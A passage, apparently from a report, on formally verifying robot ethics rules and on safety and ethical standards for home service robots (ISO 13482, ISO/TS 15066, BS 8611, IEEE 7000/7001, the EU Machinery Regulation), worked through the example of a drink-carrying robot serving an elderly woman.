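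In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a rewritten version of the consequence engine. Their model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, one robot and two humans. Each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help.

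Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property, that a human never fell in if the robot detected that the human was in danger and had a safe path to them. This doesn't show that the dithering problem was solved, because the dilemma never arose in the grid. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked the robot's way to the second. In a further calculation, the first human never fell in and the second fell in about 72% of the time, mainly because the robot's opening move took it to a far corner. These figures describe the simplified grid and differ greatly from the results with real robots.

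They also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each one have any combination of four bad results: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 65,536 cases. The engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole only when every other action would have done so too.

Bremner and colleagues checked rules from a working robot. Their software automatically translated the robot's decision code into a form that the model checker could read, which was less error-prone than rewriting it by hand. They gave the model checker every possible result of comparing the available options and proved one property for each law. For the Third Law, they proved that if the robot selected an option that put it in more danger than an alternative, the alternative was worse for the human or took the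 robot further from where she had ordered it to go. In Dennis and Fisher's simpler summary, the robot broke the Third Law only when every other option broke the First or the Second.

With two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states of the program. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. They then added the assumption that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. With this assumption, each proof took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

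The program needed the assumption to guarantee a choice, as well as for speed. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best option and the program selects nothing. Distances cannot form such a cycle, so the assumption is reasonable for this robot. It would be unsafe for a robot that compared medical treatments by the harm rate, which can form such a cycle. Bremner and colleagues also assumed that no two options have exactly the same measurements, and left removing that restriction to future work.

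These proofs cover how the robot chooses among options, given what it has predicted about each. They still hold if the simulation puts the human in the wrong place or the layer never lists the one action that would save her, so a robot can follow Asimov's laws perfectly and still let her walk into danger.

### The house that would not evacuate

A proof that software follows its rules also doesn't show that the rules are right. Even if someone had proved that Vanderelst and Winfield's robot always picked the highest-scoring action, the robot would still have gone to the slower walker first. To find that fault, someone would have had to use the model checker to test whether the robot always helps the person nearest to danger.

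Dennis and Fisher distinguish proofs about the implementation from checks of whether the rules give the right answer in specific scenarios. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Dennis and Fisher checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when it cannot use the empty field.

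Their example of rules that went wrong is a smart home that controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. They programmed it with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad results. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended results is bad.
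3. At least one intended result is good.
4. No bad result is the means to a good one.
5. The good results outweigh the bad ones overall.

Under the fourth condition, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give their organs to several others, because the death would be the means of saving the others.

In the scenario, the house is on fire at night. People can leave only if they can see, which requires the lights to be on. Dennis and Fisher assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and a utility of 10 to people being safe.

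| Option at night | Lights on | People safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do both | −1 | 10 | 9 |

Turning on the lights and evacuating is plainly right, and it is the only option with a positive total. But the program tests whether one thing caused another by asking what would have happened without it. Without the lights, people could not have seen their way out and would not have been safe. The lights use a small amount of electricity, so the program counts them as a bad means to a good end. The fourth condition forbids any such means, whether the harm is a little electricity or the death of a surgeon's patient, so the house does not evacuate.

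Dennis and Fisher mention only the fourth condition, but the lights also seem to break the second in their published simplified model, which lists the lights being on as an intended result with a utility of −1.

A goal-based house would have compared 9 with 0 and evacuated. A house with a strict priority order that put human safety first would also have evacuated. The fault came from an absolute ban that applied to any negative number, however small.

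The researchers who built the system at first disagreed about how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now favour treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on. The lights themselves then have no negative value, and the electricity is a side effect that does not help people leave. This works, but whether people get out of a burning house then depends on how a programmer models cause and effect.

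Dennis and Fisher argue that such errors can't be avoided just by asking the people affected to approve the rules in advance, as some developers hope. Each line of the smart home's rules looked sensible, and specialists in machine ethics had missed the problem. A test at noon would not have revealed it either, because nobody would have needed the lights. Dennis and Fisher tried to prove that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire, by day or by night. This kind of check exposes the fault, but only if someone thinks to ask about fires.

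Another option is to compare a machine's choices with people's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine passes if enough of its answers to ethical dilemmas match an ethicist's. The test could reveal a bad rule without anyone having to state the right one. However, the smart home would have passed unless the test included a fire at night.

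### Checking robots that learn

Engineers wrote the rules and possible actions for all of these robots by hand. More recent work also gives machines that learn a separate ethics module. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds one to an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. One part of the module works out the agent's obligations, and other parts are meant to guarantee that it meets them. The agent can keep learning to do its job, and its obligations stay outside the reward.

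*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development instead of only when it makes decisions. It also describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse the resulting behaviour. Their work extends the earlier proofs about ranked options to these three categories, which come from deontic logic.

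None of this had reached ordinary homes by mid-2025. Winfield (2025) wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that there probably would be none for some years.

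## How ISO 13482 turns harm into limits on risk

The manufacturer of a robot without an ethical layer has to predict accidents before the robot goes on sale, because the robot does not predict them as it works. Under ISO 13482, the manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces any risk that is too high and checks that the finished robot meets the requirements.

Suppose a company is designing a 60-kilogram robot to carry drinks around the home of an 82-year-old woman who walks with a stick. One hazard is a hallway collision. The robot could knock her over if she steps out of the bathroom as it passes.

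### Which robots the standard covers

The drink robot is a mobile servant robot, a robot that travels around to serve people by handling objects or exchanging information. Its category depends on its intended use. In a guide to applying the standard, ISO (2019) classes a mobile robot as industrial if it carries parts to an assembly line, but as a mobile servant robot if it fetches and carries in a household. ISO 13482 excludes medical robots, so if the drink robot dispensed medicine to a patient too, the company would also have to consider the standards for medical devices.

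ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the first edition, also covers harm to pets and property where appropriate. The robot's intended use determines which of these it must protect, so the company has to decide whether to include the woman's cat. The company must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a grandchild trying to ride on the robot.

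ISO 13482 relies on more general standards for much of its method. ISO 12100 describes risk assessment for all machinery, and ISO 13849 covers the reliability of control systems. ISO 13482 takes precedence where it differs from them. Makers of industrial robots now use the same basic procedure for risk assessment. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 standard for those robots had six paragraphs on the subject, and the 2025 edition replaced them with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

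### Finding the hazards

Under ISO 12100, the company starts by describing the machine's limits. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, explains that these include the people affected, the robot's tasks and the conditions around it. The company then looks for hazards within those limits. ISO supplies a list of typical hazards but warns that it is not complete, and requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to several sources of trouble. In the hallway, these could include:

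- **Wrong decisions by the robot.** It mistakes the woman, who is standing still, for a coat stand.
- **Differences between people.** She is less steady than the engineers who tested the robot, and knows less about how it moves.
- **Sudden movements by people or animals.** She comes through a door, or the cat jumps down from a shelf.
- **Normal movements that people do not expect.** The robot turns on the spot just as she is walking round it.
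- **Unexpected surfaces.** Water from the bathroom makes the floor slippery, and the robot takes longer to stop.

Some companies use guide words to search for hazards more systematically. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies this method to a robot that helps patients stand up. The analyst goes through each step of the robot's use and applies phrases such as "other than" to imagine how it could go wrong. In one case, the battery has enough charge but the software detects too little, so the robot doesn't start. The patient is confused but unhurt, and the paper rates the severity as "none". In other cases, the robot unbalances the patient and causes a fall, which the paper rates as "severe". One recommendation for preventing falls is to calculate the robot's maximum power consumption beforehand and display the remaining battery time.

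The drink robot's designers could examine the step "stop for a person" in the same way. The robot might stop too late, stop for the wrong object, or stop correctly and then start again while the woman is still in front of it.

### Estimating the risk

ISO allows manufacturers to design a suitable method of risk estimation for each case. One common method is the risk graph in ISO 13849, which Jacobs describes. It asks for three judgements:

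- **Severity.** Is the injury slight and usually reversible, or severe and usually irreversible?
- **Exposure.** Are people exposed to the hazard seldom or briefly, or often or for long periods?
- **Avoidance.** Can the person get out of the way under certain conditions, or is that scarcely possible?

The woman could fall and break her hip in a collision, so the company should classify the injury as severe, even though a healthy adult might only be bruised. She lives with the robot, so her exposure is frequent. She is unlikely to step back into the bathroom in time, although a more nimble person might. The collision therefore gets the worst rating on all three questions.

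This result depends heavily on which users the company considers. If it had assessed the robot only for fit adults in an office, the injury might have been slight and easier to avoid. But the company could not then use that assessment to sell the robot for frail people's homes.

### Changing the robot before adding safeguards

ISO 12100 requires the company to reduce risks first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards and finally by warning users about the risks that remain. Jacobs illustrates these steps with a robot arm that could crush someone. A designer could fit motors too weak to crush anyone, have the control system limit the arm's force, or put up a sign telling people to keep away.

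The order reflects how likely each measure is to fail. ISO notes that safe design features are likely to remain effective. A weak motor, for example, still limits the robot's force if the software crashes. ISO adds that even good safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and that users may ignore instructions.

Jacobs gives two examples of safer designs. Care-O-bot 3, a household robot from Fraunhofer, served people from a tray on one side of its body while its arm stayed folded behind its back. When the arm was working, the robot's body shielded people from it, and a soft textile cover reduced the force of any collision. Frida, a two-armed robot from ABB, had low-power motors and a surface without gaps or sharp edges.

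The drink robot's designers could similarly make it lighter, slower and softer, and round off its corners. A collision with a fit adult would then cause a bruise at worst. But even a gentle push could make the woman lose her balance, so the severity of the possible harm stays high and the company also needs safeguards that prevent contact.

### Safeguards and performance levels

A pressure-sensitive bumper can serve as a safeguard, but it detects a person only after the robot has touched them. A laser scanner can detect someone earlier by measuring distances across a flat plane. ISO uses the term "safeguarded space" for the area in which detecting a person triggers a safety function, such as slowing down. If the person enters the "protective stop space", the robot must stop. On a mobile robot, these spaces usually move with the machine, and their size has to allow for its speed and braking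 distance. According to the ISO guide, a robot can also reach a safe state by adjusting its speed as people come closer.

The scanner, the computer and the brakes could all develop faults. ISO 13849 therefore sets a required performance level for each safety function, from a for the least reliable to e for the most. The three judgements in the risk graph determine the level:

| Severity | Exposure | Person may be able to avoid harm | Person can scarcely avoid harm |
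|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Often or long | b | c |
| Severe | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Severe | Often or long | d | e |

For the 82-year-old woman, the protective stop needs level e. If she could usually step aside, the required level would be d. If the company could also make every likely injury slight, it would fall to b. Safer design therefore lets the company rely less on electronics. The 2025 standard for industrial robots works similarly, according to Axelent, a maker of machine guards. Light, slow and weak robots need level b for their safety functions, and other industrial robots need level d.

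A standard for a particular type of machine can also set minimum levels directly. Jacobs lists the levels that a draft of the first edition of ISO 13482 proposed for robots that carry people. A small, slow robot with one standing passenger needed level c for its protective stop, while larger or faster ones needed level e. The larger robots also needed level e for avoiding hazardous collisions. According to a footnote, sensors might not achieve this, in which case manufacturers had to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as reasonably practicable. A risk graph can likewise require a level of reliability for the home robot that no affordable sensor provides.

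### How a control system reaches its level

The simplest control system has a single chain of parts from sensor to brakes, so one fault can disable the whole safety function. Automatic tests make it likely that the system will find a fault before anyone needs the function. A more reliable design duplicates the whole control system, including the sensors, so that if one channel fails, the other can still stop the robot. Jacobs notes that the highest category also needs protection against undetected faults that accumulate and against a single cause that disables both channels.

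Faults with a common cause can matter more than the reliability of either channel. Suppose each channel develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and the robot tests both every 10 hours. Independent faults would disable both channels between two tests about once in a billion hours. But if one fault in twenty comes from something that affects both channels, such as spilled tea, the robot loses its protective stop about once in 2 million hours. A third identical scanner would help little if the tea reached all three.

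### Failures across a fleet

ISO 13849 defines each performance level by a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The ranges are easier to interpret for a fleet than for a single robot, so the last column of this table assumes that 10,000 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures in the fleet per year |
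|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 500 to 5,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 150 to 500 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 to 150 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 5 to 50 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 to 5 |

The boundary between performance levels c and d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one per million hours. If a manufacturer's fleet has 10,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, it runs for 50 million hours a year. At that rate it would have 50 dangerous failures a year, or about one a week. The owner of one robot would expect a failure about once every 200 years.

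Published failure rates for real robots can be lower than their level requires. In its *safety functions overview*, MiR, a maker of mobile robots, lists a failure rate of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop on one of its machines. That would produce about three failures a year in the fleet. The rate is in the range for level e, but MiR rates the function d. For a higher level, manufacturers have to meet requirements on the system's structure and guard against faults in its design and software, as well as achieve a low failure rate.

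A dangerous failure means that the protective stop would not work if someone needed it. It leads to an injury only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault, fails to get clear, and is hit hard enough to be hurt. Suppose each of the 50 faults lasts 10 hours, and someone relies on the protective stop once in every 100 hours of operation. About 5 of the 50 faults would then lead to a collision. If one collision in five caused an injury, the fleet would have one such injury a year.

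People can also get hurt when every safety function works as designed. The robot may skid on a wet floor, or its sensor may fail to detect dark clothing. The failure rates do not include these accidents because nothing has broken. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested a library robot with objects covered in denim or molleton, a cloth that reflects little light, and with the leg of a charcoal grill. The test included the robot's depth camera because public spaces are difficult for such sensors, although only the bumper was part of a safety function.

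### Warnings and tests

After changing the design and adding safeguards, the company must tell users about the remaining risks. It might warn in the manual that the robot takes longer to stop on a wet floor and advise the woman to keep the hallway dry. A warning is the weakest measure, especially for someone who cannot read small print or might forget the advice, so the company may not use one in place of a practical change to the robot.

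The company must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO lists eight ways to check the requirements, including inspections, practical tests, measurements, observing the robot at work, and examining its software and circuit diagrams. A separate ISO report (2020) describes test methods, such as checks of protective sensors and of operation on slippery floors. It also covers collision injury measurements and force control.

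Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare has a test protocol for a cart that follows a worker and might run into them if they stop. The tester first checks how the manufacturer chose the performance level required of the safety system, then checks the circuit diagrams and calculations to confirm that the system reaches that level and is separate from the ordinary controls. Finally, the tester pulls a mannequin in work trousers along at 2 metres per second with the cart following, then stops the mannequin. The cart passes if it comes to rest at least 30 centimetres from the mannequin.

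The trial tests whether the cart can detect a pair of trousers, which a calculated failure rate does not show, but a single successful stop is almost no evidence about whether the brakes fail once in a million hours. In a trial of the drink robot, the mannequin would need to come through a doorway, since that is how the woman is likely to meet the robot.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, adds that tests of individual components are not enough. A company may have good evidence for its collision filter and its learned software separately, but it has to assess whether the complete robot meets the standard in the conditions where people will use it.

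### What makes a risk unacceptable

Asimov's First Law forbids harm and makes no exception for small risks, whereas ISO 13482 forbids only risks above an acceptable level. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the public draft of the second edition, defines a hazardous speed as the speed of a point on the robot "that creates an unacceptable risk", and it defines a hazardous force in the same way. The first edition's definitions of speed and force limits also refer to unacceptable risk.

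The definitions give no figures for speed or force. According to ISO, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the robot's intended use. A speed of half a metre per second might be acceptable in an office corridor but hazardous outside the woman's bathroom. A robot that helps people stand up has to push against their bodies with more force than would be acceptable from a robot that only brings drinks.

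This flexibility makes the standard usable for many kinds of robot, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge how much risk to accept. Two companies could assess the same hallway, choose different speed limits and both claim to conform. A company that wants faster deliveries has a reason to accept more risk. ISO requires the manufacturer to support its decision by validating its measurements and showing that any numbers taken from elsewhere suit the application. An inspector can question that evidence, but cannot always point to a numerical limit in the standard that the company has exceeded.

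A limit chosen by the company, such as 0.3 metres per second near people, can still be a constraint in the strict sense. The company weighs the benefits and risks when it designs the robot, and the robot does not weigh them again while operating. This also gives a practical answer to D'Alessandro's doubt about applying absolute bans to merely risky acts. Engineers can ban everything above a chosen level of risk, though they still have to defend that level.

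### Limits on contact with the body

Data on how much contact people can tolerate would help companies choose more consistent limits. When ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482 in 2014, it warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed. Industrial robots once had a simple guideline of 150 newtons of force or 80 watts of power, but later editions of the industrial standard omitted it, according to Ikeda's presentation on evaluating the safety of service and care robots. A single figure applies equally to a hit on the thigh and a hit on the face.

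In 2016, ISO published a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, ISO/TS 15066. As *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains, it gives separate limits on force and pressure for different regions of the body. Safety measures must either prevent a collision or keep it below these limits. The specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. Its force limits include these:

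| Part of the body | Trapped | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh or knee | 220 N | 440 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N |

A sharp corner can exceed the pressure limit even when the total force is low, so both limits matter.

The specification also has a model for converting a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring between the person and the robot. Let m be the robot's moving mass, M the effective mass of the body part, k its stiffness and F the force limit. In a collision at speed v, the energy that goes into compressing the spring is ½μv², where μ = mM/(m + M). A spring that reaches force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

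v = F / √(μk).

For a thigh, the specification uses an effective mass of 75 kilograms and a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. With the 60-kilogram drink robot, μ is about 33 kilograms, and the speed limit for a brief impact is 440 / √(33.3 × 50,000), or about 0.34 metres per second, roughly a quarter of normal walking pace. Reducing the robot's mass to 20 kilograms would raise the limit to about 0.5 metres per second. The lower leg is stiffer and has a lower force limit, so the 60-kilogram robot could travel at only about 0.18 metres per second. The company would have to use the lowest speed limit among the body parts the robot might hit.

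ISO has since incorporated the specification into its 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*. The specification's limits come largely from research on pain in adults, and they suit workers better than the woman in the hallway. She might fall after a push that does not hurt her, so the company could keep the robot below every force limit and still fail to prevent the most important injury, one caused by a fall.

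ISO acknowledged in 2014 that it lacked complete data for children, elderly people and pregnant women, and said it would include more data in a future edition. The 2024 draft has no annex of contact limits for these groups, and ISO/TS 15066 is not among the standards it requires manufacturers to use. Both editions require manufacturers to consider whether the data in two other standards, on body dimensions and the speed at which people approach machines, apply to the robot's intended users, particularly elderly people and children. It would be sensible to apply the same caution to contact limits, and ISO's general rule that manufacturers must validate numbers taken from other sources supports this.

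### Wrong decisions by the robot

Collisions can also happen when every part of the robot works but its software makes a poor choice. Clause 5.12 of the first edition, on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", requires manufacturers to ensure that wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. It gives two ways to reduce that risk: making the decision more reliable, or limiting the harm that a wrong decision could do.

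Suppose the drink robot slows down for people but passes furniture at full speed. Once an hour, it has to decide whether an upright shape in the hallway is the woman or a coat stand, and it is right 999 times in 1,000. It would then make a wrong decision about once in 1,000 hours, while a safety function at level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The fleet of 10,000 robots would make 50,000 wrong decisions a year, and still 5,000 if better cameras and software cut the error rate to a tenth.

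Alternatively, the robot can pass every upright shape slowly. A wrong decision about the coat stand would then not affect the woman's safety, though her tea would arrive a little later. Limiting the harm is often more practical than perfecting the decision, because a speed limit is much easier to check than a system for recognising people. This approach works less well when the robot's job is to make the decision, such as judging whether someone on the floor has fallen or is exercising, because a speed limit can't prevent the harm caused by failing to call for help.

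In its 2019 guide, ISO made the manufacturer fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions and told it to judge carefully which decisions the robot could make alone. ISO took this position partly because such robots had little autonomy and often made only simple decisions. That description fits robots that use large AI models to plan their actions less well. The conclusion about responsibility may still be right, but it needs a better reason, for example that the manufacturer chose to install the model and had the best opportunity to test it.

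Learned software also makes it harder to predict the consequences of a wrong decision. Guidance from ISO (2021) explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment, but only for machines designed to act within specified limits. It excludes machines that can go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, and safety systems that use AI. A company could therefore use the guidance for a learned route planner whose speed and working area have fixed limits, but not for a learned system that decides when to trigger the protective stop.

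The standard also covers only some of the ways a decision can be wrong. Winfield and colleagues observe that the hazards it lists concern safety, not ethics. If the robot recorded the woman's private conversations, a collision assessment would not reveal the problem. However, the 2024 draft has clauses on mental stress and data privacy.

### What the second edition changes

The second edition covers service robots in both personal and professional use, so it would apply to a robot serving drinks in a hotel as well as one in a home. The 2024 draft from ISO makes several other changes:

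- It removes the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them.
- It adds requirements for cybersecurity and data protection.
- It adds requirements for robots that use lifts, with examples of how to test them.
- It treats wearable robots, such as powered suits that support a person's movements, in much more detail.
- It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, as well as driverless industrial trucks.
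- It limits the scope primarily to human safety, whereas the first edition also mentioned pets and property.

The cybersecurity requirements address a weakness that earlier safety assessments could miss. A protective stop that rarely fails gives little protection if an intruder can switch it off. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, in which a single minus sign turned a helpful robot into a misleading one, shows why it matters who can change the software, as well as how reliable it is.

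The draft also has a mandatory annex on the performance of safety functions. It bases the required level on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether it could be avoided. Another annex gives a worked example. The drink robot's company would still have to justify its answers about the woman in the hallway.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for formal approval on 24 July 2025. The latest available entry, from August 2026, still listed the 2014 edition as in force and the revision as a final draft. A catalogue listed the European version as unpublished but gave its publication date as 22 March 2026. ISO has also begun drafting a common safety standard for service and industrial robots, which notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

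## Ethical standards and the law behind safety standards

A robot that brings drinks to an 82-year-old woman could pass every collision test and still harm her. She might come to believe that it is fond of her, or stop wearing her fall-alarm bracelet because she trusts the robot to notice a fall. Its cameras might record her getting dressed, and her daughter might visit less often because the robot is there. Contact limits and protective stops would not prevent these harms. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve people's wellbeing, notes that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions.

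### Harms that come with benefits

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and identified at least 60 ethical issues. Many of the hazards among them have an opposite benefit.

| Issue | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The robot collects health data and sends it elsewhere | A robot with no personal interest in the user may intrude less than a human carer |
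| Human contact | People visit less, and the user becomes lonelier | Someone who would otherwise be alone has company, as in a pandemic |
| Dependence | The user relies on a machine that may break down | The user relies less on other people |

These hazards are harder to manage than a collision, because a designer can reduce the force of a collision without taking away anything the woman values. Taking away a robot that keeps her company might lead her family to spend time with her again, or it might leave her with no company at all.

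Leineweber and colleagues found that the literature treats deception mainly as a hazard, especially when someone with dementia interacts with a robot that resembles a person or an animal. Privacy also becomes a bigger problem when a robot can move. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that a robot can collect data in places that a fixed camera or microphone would not reach.

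### Risk assessment for ethical hazards

In 2016, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard extends the safety engineer's risk procedure to ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely the hazard affects people.

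The guide lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each, it gives the risk, measures to reduce it and ways to check that those measures work. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the guide, reproduces an entry that would have helped Andrew, the robot whom bullies ordered to dismantle himself. The hazard is that a robot trusts a human inappropriately, and the risk is malign or inadequate control. The remedy is to give the robot a model of appropriate human control, which the designers check by verifying the software and consulting experts.

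Designers first identify everyone the robot could affect, then estimate the ethical risks. They reduce these risks in the same order as for physical hazards, with design changes first and warnings last. They aim to make each risk as low as reasonably practicable. As a general principle, it should also be no higher than if a human did the same job.

Comparing the robot with a human carer works better for some hazards than for others. It helps with privacy, because a human carer also sees the woman undressed but doesn't keep a video, so the robot shouldn't either. It helps less with deception, because a carer who tells the woman "I'm fond of you" may well mean it, while the drink robot would be repeating a phrase that somebody chose for its effect.

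Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. It recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs and tickles, chats through an online AI system and lets parents watch and speak through it. One hazard is deception, with the risk that the child comes to believe the bear has feelings for her. They rated this risk as medium and would design the chatbot never to use phrases such as "I like you". This is a design change, the preferred kind of measure, and a tester can look for the banned phrases. But the bear still turns its face towards the child and responds when she tickles it, which could create the same belief without words.

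They gave a high rating to the risk that parents would come to rely on the bear as a child minder, and recommended removing that function. To limit obsessive play, they suggested that the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. A toy doesn't need sleep, however, so the announcement would slightly increase another hazard, that of deceiving the child.

BSI issued a revised edition in 2023, updating the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the advice on verification so that users can identify ethical risks better (BSI, 2023). In *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explained that it made the changes because new types of robot had brought new hazards since 2016, and warned that the proposed remedies might not be sufficient in every scenario.

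BS 8611 is guidance, and the foreword to the first edition ruled out claims of compliance. A company can therefore ignore the deception hazard without breaking a rule, unless some other rule covers it.

### Principles for people, and standards for engineers

The guidelines in BS 8611 draw partly on the British research councils' five rules of 2010, which Boden and colleagues addressed to people, not robots. Under one rule, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that a robot is a machine. This rule is narrower than the deception hazard in BS 8611. It might allow a teddy bear that a child happens to love, but it would not allow one that pleads with her to buy new songs. The five rules are much shorter than a standard and include no procedure for finding hazards or testing remedies.

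The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has gone further into procedure. It launched an ethics initiative in 2016, and Winfield and colleagues counted 13 working groups drafting standards by 2020. Two of the results, both from 2021, take different approaches:

- **IEEE 7000** describes a process for value-based design. A team finds out what matters to the people a system will affect, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. For the drink robot, dignity might become a requirement to switch off the cameras in the bathroom.
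- **IEEE 7001** concerns a property of the finished system, its transparency. It defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. A robot that comes only with a manual is less transparent to the woman than one she can ask why it has just stopped.

A team could follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still rank the values badly. An inspector can test more definite requirements under IEEE 7001, but a robot that explains itself well can still be a bad influence on its user.

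### Can deception have a limit?

A force limit is useful because laboratories can measure force, researchers have studied how much force causes pain, and a second laboratory should get much the same result. Winfield and Winkle note that psychological hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures and that the risks may differ between cultures. They advise designers to run trials with a wide range of users and have psychologists or social scientists help interpret the results.

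A company could try to invent a limit for deception, for example by asking 100 users after a month whether the robot cares about them and redesigning it if more than five said yes. But the result would depend on the wording of the question, and some people would mean yes only figuratively, as when they call a car stubborn. A user with dementia might answer differently from one day to the next. The company would also have no evidence that harm begins at five users in 100, or that the belief harms everyone who holds it.

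Over-reliance is easier to measure because it affects what people expect and do. Suppose the robot detects 90 of every 100 falls, but its users expect it to detect 99. The company could set a limit on that gap and improve the robot or the instructions until the gap was within the limit. The company could also count how many people stop wearing their fall bracelets after the robot arrives, though this could mislead. In the accident that Winfield and colleagues imagined, the woman had forgotten her bracelet, but it would not have helped her because it sent its signal through the same home hub that had lost contact with the robot.

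Some limits that protect privacy are even simpler. A company can specify which rooms the robot may film and how many seconds of video it may keep, and an auditor can check both.

A ban on a robot saying "I like you" limits deception only indirectly, since a company can obey it and still sell a deceptive toy. Force limits have some of the same weaknesses, because they use pain in adults as a substitute for injury. But force limits are based on measurements of pain, while no agreed data link a robot's phrases to its user's beliefs, so designers can't yet set a limit on how deceived a user may be, only on what the robot does.

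### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Manufacturers can normally choose whether to follow a standard, but some standards have a legal effect in the EU. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets mandatory safety requirements in general terms. For example, accessible parts must have no sharp edges likely to cause injury, as far as the machine's purpose allows. A European standards organisation fills in the technical detail in a standard. The European Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once this is done, a machine that conforms to this harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

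The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A standard on collisions, for example, does not help a company show that its machine meets the requirements on hacking. National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a machine that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk.

Following a standard can also affect who checks a machine. The manufacturer may assess its own design for most types of machine. For some riskier products, including chainsaws and devices that detect people, it may do so only if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must involve an independent body. Safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning always need assessment by an independent body.

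The company making the drink robot would first have to check whether the Regulation applies to the robot. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with wifi might count as one. If the same robot served guests in a hotel, it would not be for domestic use. *Who Owns The Robot?* cites 2023 work by Winfield and Studley, who found a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes.

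### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left that date unchanged, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment gives the same date.

The European Union sets several requirements for machines that have self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy:

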